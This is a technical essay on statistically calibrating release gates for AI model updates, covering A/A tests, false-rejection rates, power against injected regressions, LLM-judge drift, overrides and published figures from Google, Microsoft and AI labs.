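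Recording verdicts on real releases shows how often the gate disagrees with the engineers, but it provides little evidence about power. The lab releases about 12 updates in three months, so if 10% of updates are truly worse, only about one of them will be bad. The lab therefore has to use injected regressions to measure power.

The last level requires a rate below 5% because a gate that meets its 2% budget can hardly ever be shown to meet it. A gate with a true rate of 1.8% has a 77% chance of passing the 181-run test, but only a 7% chance of passing the plan that requires 149 runs without a rejection.

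Running 181 canaries back to back takes a year. In the meantime, the lab can let the gate roll back updates on its own when a drop is very large, such as five standard errors or more. An identical model would show a drop that large in about one reading in 3.5 million. Even if the true noise were twice the lab's estimate, it would do so in only 0.6% of readings.

Microsoft follows a similar order, described in *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019). Its system alerts data scientists and the feature's owners when a metric moves past a set threshold. The owners can also ask for an automatic shutdown, but only for effects that are "extremely harmful".

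Authority can also differ from check to check. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) describes a gate that an Italian consulting firm uses on assistants that answer questions from a client's documents. Each metric is set to observe, review or block. Metrics that depend on an AI judge start at review and can block only after the judge has agreed closely enough with human labels, preferably on 100 or more of the client's own cases. Failures on a fixed list, such as leaked personal data, block a release even if the metric is set to observe. This exception is reasonable as long as the leak detector seldom errs.

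### One complete calibration

The invented lab starts with its 2% budget, a cut-off of about 1.3 points on the benchmark check, and canary thresholds planned for 48 hourly readings.

With the gate at the record level, the lab does 30 complete runs over two months, and three end in rejection. A gate within its budget would reject three or more about 2% of the time, so the total is suspicious but not conclusive. The individual checks give stronger evidence, because all three rejections came from the benchmark check. A check with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail three or more of 30 runs about four times in a million.

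Across the 30 runs, the score difference has a standard deviation of 0.82 points, twice what the exact test assumes, so something must be shifting the scores within a run together. The engineers confirm that both copies had the same weights, settings and type of server. They then take the stored answers from one run and have the judge grade them in ten new sessions. The scores for these identical answers have a standard deviation of about 0.45 points. The judge is more lenient in some sessions than in others, and the gate had been grading each version in a separate session.

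The engineers change the gate so that the judge grades both versions' answers in one mixed session, with no indication of which version wrote each answer. When they regrade the 30 stored runs this way, the standard deviation falls to 0.52 points. That is still more than flips alone would produce, perhaps because of differences between servers. With the old cut-off, the check would reject an identical model about 0.7% of the time, so the lab raises the cut-off to 3.09 × 0.52, or 1.6 points.

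The repaired gate then rejects none of 30 fresh runs. This is weak evidence by itself, because the unrepaired gate, with a false-rejection rate of about 8%, would also have passed all 30 about 9% of the time. The spread of the scores is better evidence. Their standard deviation is 0.50 points, and a value that low would occur only about one time in 1,000 if the true standard deviation were still 0.82. A simulation based on the measured noise puts the whole gate's false-rejection rate at 1.8%.

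To measure power, the lab takes past updates that turned out well and corrupts enough of their answers to lower the score by two points. The gate rejects 47 of 60 such candidates, or 78%, with a 95% interval of about 66% to 87%. This rate matches the power formula's prediction. The formula also gives the check only a 12% chance of catching a one-point drop. With this test done, the lab can give the gate authority to block updates.

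The benchmark check catches a drop of about two points 80% of the time, and smaller drops less often. Splitting the benchmark into ten runs on separate servers would let it catch a drop of about 1.7 points at the same rate, but that would change the gate, so the lab would need to confirm its error rates again. The lab records the two-point limit next to the false-rejection rate so that nobody takes a pass as proof that the score hasn't fallen by one point.

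### Tuning runs and certifying runs

The lab could not have counted its first 30 runs as evidence for the repaired gate, because it had used them to choose the new cut-off. As an extreme example, suppose a lab sets each check's threshold just above the largest drop that check showed in 30 A/A runs. The gate then passes all 30. But on each check, a new run's drop is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 31, so it has a 1/31 (3.2%) chance of exceeding the threshold. With 20 independent checks, the gate would reject an identical model in about 48% of new runs.

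Calculating a threshold from the standard deviation is much safer, but the estimate of the standard deviation can also be wrong, and fresh runs give the lab a chance to notice. If the lab responds by changing the threshold again, those runs have become tuning runs, and it needs another fresh set.

Maiorano correctly set the marketing assistant's thresholds on earlier runs, before the formal four-week study. But the test suite grew from 59 scenarios to 133 during the study, so the later runs tested a different gate. CloudKitchens' *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* describes a canary that uses the Mann-Whitney test because it gave the fewest false positives on the company's evaluation data. Because that data was used to choose the test, the test's false positive rate will tend to be lower there than on new releases. Choosing by false positives alone also favours tests that rarely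 detect anything.

### Changes that void a calibration

A calibration applies to one gate in one setting. The table lists common changes and the evidence that the lab then has to renew.

| Change | What it can alter | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New or extra benchmark questions | Flip rate, links between questions | Benchmark reruns and injected regressions |
| New judge, or a new prompt for the judge | Leniency, session shifts, preference for a style | Regrading of stored answers, comparison with human labels |
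| New hardware or serving software | Flip rate, run shifts, gaps between servers | Full-path A/A tests on each platform |
| New mix of users or requests | Variation between users, outliers | Reshuffles of recent weeks, then a live split |
| New metric or logging code | Everything about that check | Reshuffles and injected faults |
| New stopping rule, threshold or retry policy | The whole gate's error rates | Replay of stored readings, then fresh runs |

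After most of these changes, the lab can retest only the affected checks and rerun the simulation for the whole gate. The lab should be equally careful with a new kind of update. If it calibrated the gate on compressed models that flip 10% of answers, the error rates may not hold for a retrained model that flips 25%.

A new judge is especially risky because A/A tests can't show whether it recognises good answers. A judge close to guessing would still treat two identical models alike and pass every test. Zeloni and colleagues tested two judges on 1,200 answers, measuring the chance that a judge scores an answer supported by its source documents above an unsupported one, which would be 50% for guessing. The chance was 60% for GPT-4.1 nano, although its output was always in the right format, and 78% for GPT-4o, ranging from 62% to 88% depending on the subject area. Their protocol therefore ties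 each validation to an exact model, set of grading instructions and threshold, and any change of judge cancels it.

Hardware changes can matter just as much. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. According to the company's account of its 2025 server bugs, quoted by InfoQ, each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. An A/A test on one type of chip is therefore weak evidence about the others.

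The lab can only react to changes it knows about, so it needs to record the whole configuration for every run. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes this practice for a system that filters false alarms about leaked passwords and keys. The team logs the prompt, model, dataset version and system configuration for each run, changes one major variable at a time, and repeats the evaluation after any meaningful change.

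### Permanent A/A comparisons

Some changes happen without the lab deciding on them, such as when a provider updates a rented judge or users start sending longer requests. The lab can detect such drift by permanently running A/A comparisons alongside its real releases. Both groups of users get the incumbent model, so this mainly takes computing and engineering time.

Counting rejections is a slow way to detect drift. Suppose the noise in the benchmark check doubles, which raises the gate's false-rejection rate to roughly 8%. Ten A/A runs, or 20 days of canaries, would then include at least one rejection just over half the time. A healthy gate would also have at least one rejection in 17% of such periods.

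The size of the differences gives an earlier warning. For each check, the lab divides each A/A difference by its expected standard deviation, squares the result and adds up ten of these squares. The sum should be around 10, and it exceeds 29.6 by chance only 0.1% of the time. If the noise has doubled, the sum exceeds that limit 69% of the time. With 20 checks and a new set of ten runs every 20 days, a false alarm would occur about once in three years.

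Because A/A comparisons can't detect a loss of power, the lab should also resubmit one or two damaged models every month and confirm that the gate still rejects them.

### Overrides and doubtful rollbacks

Engineers will sometimes release a candidate that the gate rejected, or hold back one that it passed. For each override, the lab should record any failed checks, who made the decision and why, before anyone knows the outcome. Overridden rejections are valuable because they are one of the few ways to see how a rejected candidate performs in full service. They are a biased sample, though, since engineers choose the candidates they already believe to be harmless.

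Counting overrides also helps detect problems. If about 18% of the lab's five or so rejections a year are false, as in the earlier calculation, roughly one override a year is justified. If engineers override three or four rejections a year, either the gate has drifted or they are releasing real regressions.

An override can look right at first and later prove wrong. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a case at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The monitoring system, also called Gandalf, stopped an update to the service that allocates computing resources because failures had appeared in a different component. The team behind the update said from experience that the failures were unrelated, and the release manager bypassed the stop. When Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, the team investigated further and found a real regression. Anyone who had classified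 the first stop on the team's word would have recorded it as a false alarm.

The people who wrote an update shouldn't be the only ones to judge whether its rollback was justified, and a closed ticket doesn't settle that either. GitHub warns that a developer may close one of its alerts because the leaked key has been replaced, because the risk is acceptable, or to unblock some work. None of these reasons means the alert was false.

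Rerunning the comparison on fresh data is more reliable. The lab can't reuse the original data, because the gate rejected the candidate for looking bad on them. Suppose the lab decides beforehand that a drop of one point matters, then runs both versions four more times. The 95% interval around the new result extends about half a point either way.

- **True rejection:** the new drop is 1.8 points, so the interval lies entirely above one point.
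- **False rejection:** the new drop is 0.2 points, so the interval lies entirely below one point.
- **Undetermined:** the new drop is 0.8 points, so the interval includes one point.

A fourth label is useful when the harm was real but the candidate didn't cause it. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a faulty update deleted a folder, with no immediate effect. The failures started only when a later, non-faulty update needed the folder, and Gandalf attributed them to the later update.

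The lab should keep the undetermined cases in its statistics. If ten rollbacks in two years include six true, one false and three undetermined, between 10% and 40% of them were false. Leaving out the undetermined cases would give 14%, which looks more precise than the evidence allows.

Some rollbacks will stay undetermined because the fault appeared only with real users, and repeating the canary could harm more of them. Privacy rules can also make faults harder to investigate. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic says its 2025 bugs were harder to reproduce because its internal controls limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't reported.

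### Deployment systems at Google and Microsoft

Google's Canary Analysis Service leaves every action to the release tool, so a team can give the gate authority in stages by changing what the tool does with a FAIL, without touching the analysis. The service learns from past verdicts, which suppresses many false alarms but can also hide a long-standing fault. For a metric with no history, it starts with its most lenient setting.

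Davidovič and Beyer give no false-alarm rate. Their team looked for missed regressions by reading reports on large outages and asking which ones the service could have prevented. They also considered letting some failed releases through to measure the service's value, but expected no clear answer because so many factors determine how bad an outage becomes. They believe the service has prevented hundreds of serious outages. In 2018, they were still only considering measuring normal noise from unchanged servers alone, which is close to a permanent A/A test.

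Microsoft's *Safe Velocity* sets the requirements for a release at each stage according to what that stage can detect. A release passes through successively larger groups of users, called rings, with a randomized comparison in each. Before using the method on a new product, a team runs an A/A test in every ring to check the set-up and measure the noise, then calculates the smallest change each ring can detect.

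| Ring | Users | Change it aims to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and volunteers | Up to several hundred | About 10% |
| Other employees | Hundreds to thousands | About 10% |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | About 3% for basic health metrics, 1% for main success metrics |
| Everyone | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 0.5% or less |

A pass in an early ring therefore means only that nothing has gone badly wrong. Among Microsoft Office releases in the two smallest rings, 35% showed a statistically significant change (p < 0.01) in a basic health metric, such as the crash rate. Xia and colleagues don't say how many of these changes were real faults, though they present the figure as proof that the method is sensitive. If a release had 20 independent metrics of this kind, at least one would cross that threshold by chance in 18% of A/A tests.

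Gandalf monitors error signals across Azure, where more than 300 updates may be in progress on one day, to identify the update responsible for each unusual rise in errors. Li and colleagues report its precision, the share of stops that were correct, and its recall, the share of bad updates that it stopped.

For updates to the machines that host customers' software, the reported precision was 92.4%, so about one stop in 13 was a false alarm. The 100% recall means that no bad update caused a high-impact outage, but it doesn't count any smaller regressions that got through.

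The Gandalf paper gives enough detail to check its figures for the services that manage those machines. Gandalf judged more than 1,200 regional deployments and stopped 39, two of which were false alarms. It missed two real faults. Precision is 37 out of 39, or 94.9%, as reported. Recall should be the same, because Gandalf caught 37 faults and missed two, but the paper gives 99.8%. That figure fits dividing the two misses by all 1,200 deployments and subtracting the result from 100%, although most of those deployments had no faults to catch.

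The same counts give a false-rejection rate of two in about 1,160 sound deployments, or 0.17%. With so few events, the true rate could be from about 0.02% to 0.6%, and the true recall from about 83% to 99%. The counts also depend on how well people recognised which stops were right and which faults Gandalf had missed.

Gandalf's history supports basing a gate's authority on evidence. Engineers were sceptical at first but began enforcing its decisions after it found faults that experts had missed. Many teams now continue a rollout only if Gandalf approves it. Li and colleagues also found that teams want different error rates. Teams with few engineers prefer fewer false alarms, while teams running critical services accept more false alarms to avoid missing a fault.

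### What AI companies disclose

Some developers of gates for AI systems have published error rates. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* gives a false-alarm rate and the smallest fault that each metric reliably catches. Balachandran reports 2,406 trials without a false alarm, mostly on simple classifiers, which puts the false-alarm rate below about 0.12% if the trials were independent. In simulations by Zeloni and colleagues, the consulting firm's gate passed 22% to 35% of worse versions, while a simpler gate passed 29% to 42%.

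The rule used by Zeloni and colleagues also produces many false alarms on small test sets. It sends a version to review if there is at least a 50% probability that its score has dropped by more than three points, and blocks it if that probability reaches 80%. With 100 cases, an 80% pass rate and independent results for the two versions, it would stop a version identical to the current one about 27% of the time, mostly for review. Zeloni and colleagues accept these false alarms deliberately, because a review takes a consultant's time while a missed regression can cause an incident for the client.

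The gate automatically rejected two builds in Maiorano's 38 runs, and the paper calls both confirmed regressions. They were confirmed by removing one check from the gate and finding that both builds would then have passed. This shows which check caused the rejections, but it isn't independent evidence that the rejections were right.

The companies with the most users disclose much less. OpenAI has explained which evaluations can block a launch and has promised to add a test phase for volunteers. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For changes that might reduce the model's intelligence, it has promised longer trial periods and gradual releases. Saberidokht mentions automatic rollback at Airbnb but not its error rate. GitHub sets a limit on how many real leaks its filter may miss but doesn't disclose it.

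None of these four accounts gives the rate at which a gate rejects harmless updates or the size of regression it reliably catches, and no major AI lab appears to have published either figure for its own release gate. The labs may measure both internally, but without the figures, outsiders can't tell whether the regressions that reached users of ChatGPT and Claude were ones that sensitive tests missed by chance or ones too small or unusual for the tests to catch. A lab could publish its number of A/A runs, how many of them the gate rejected and the smallest drop the gate catches 80% of the time without revealing its test questions.
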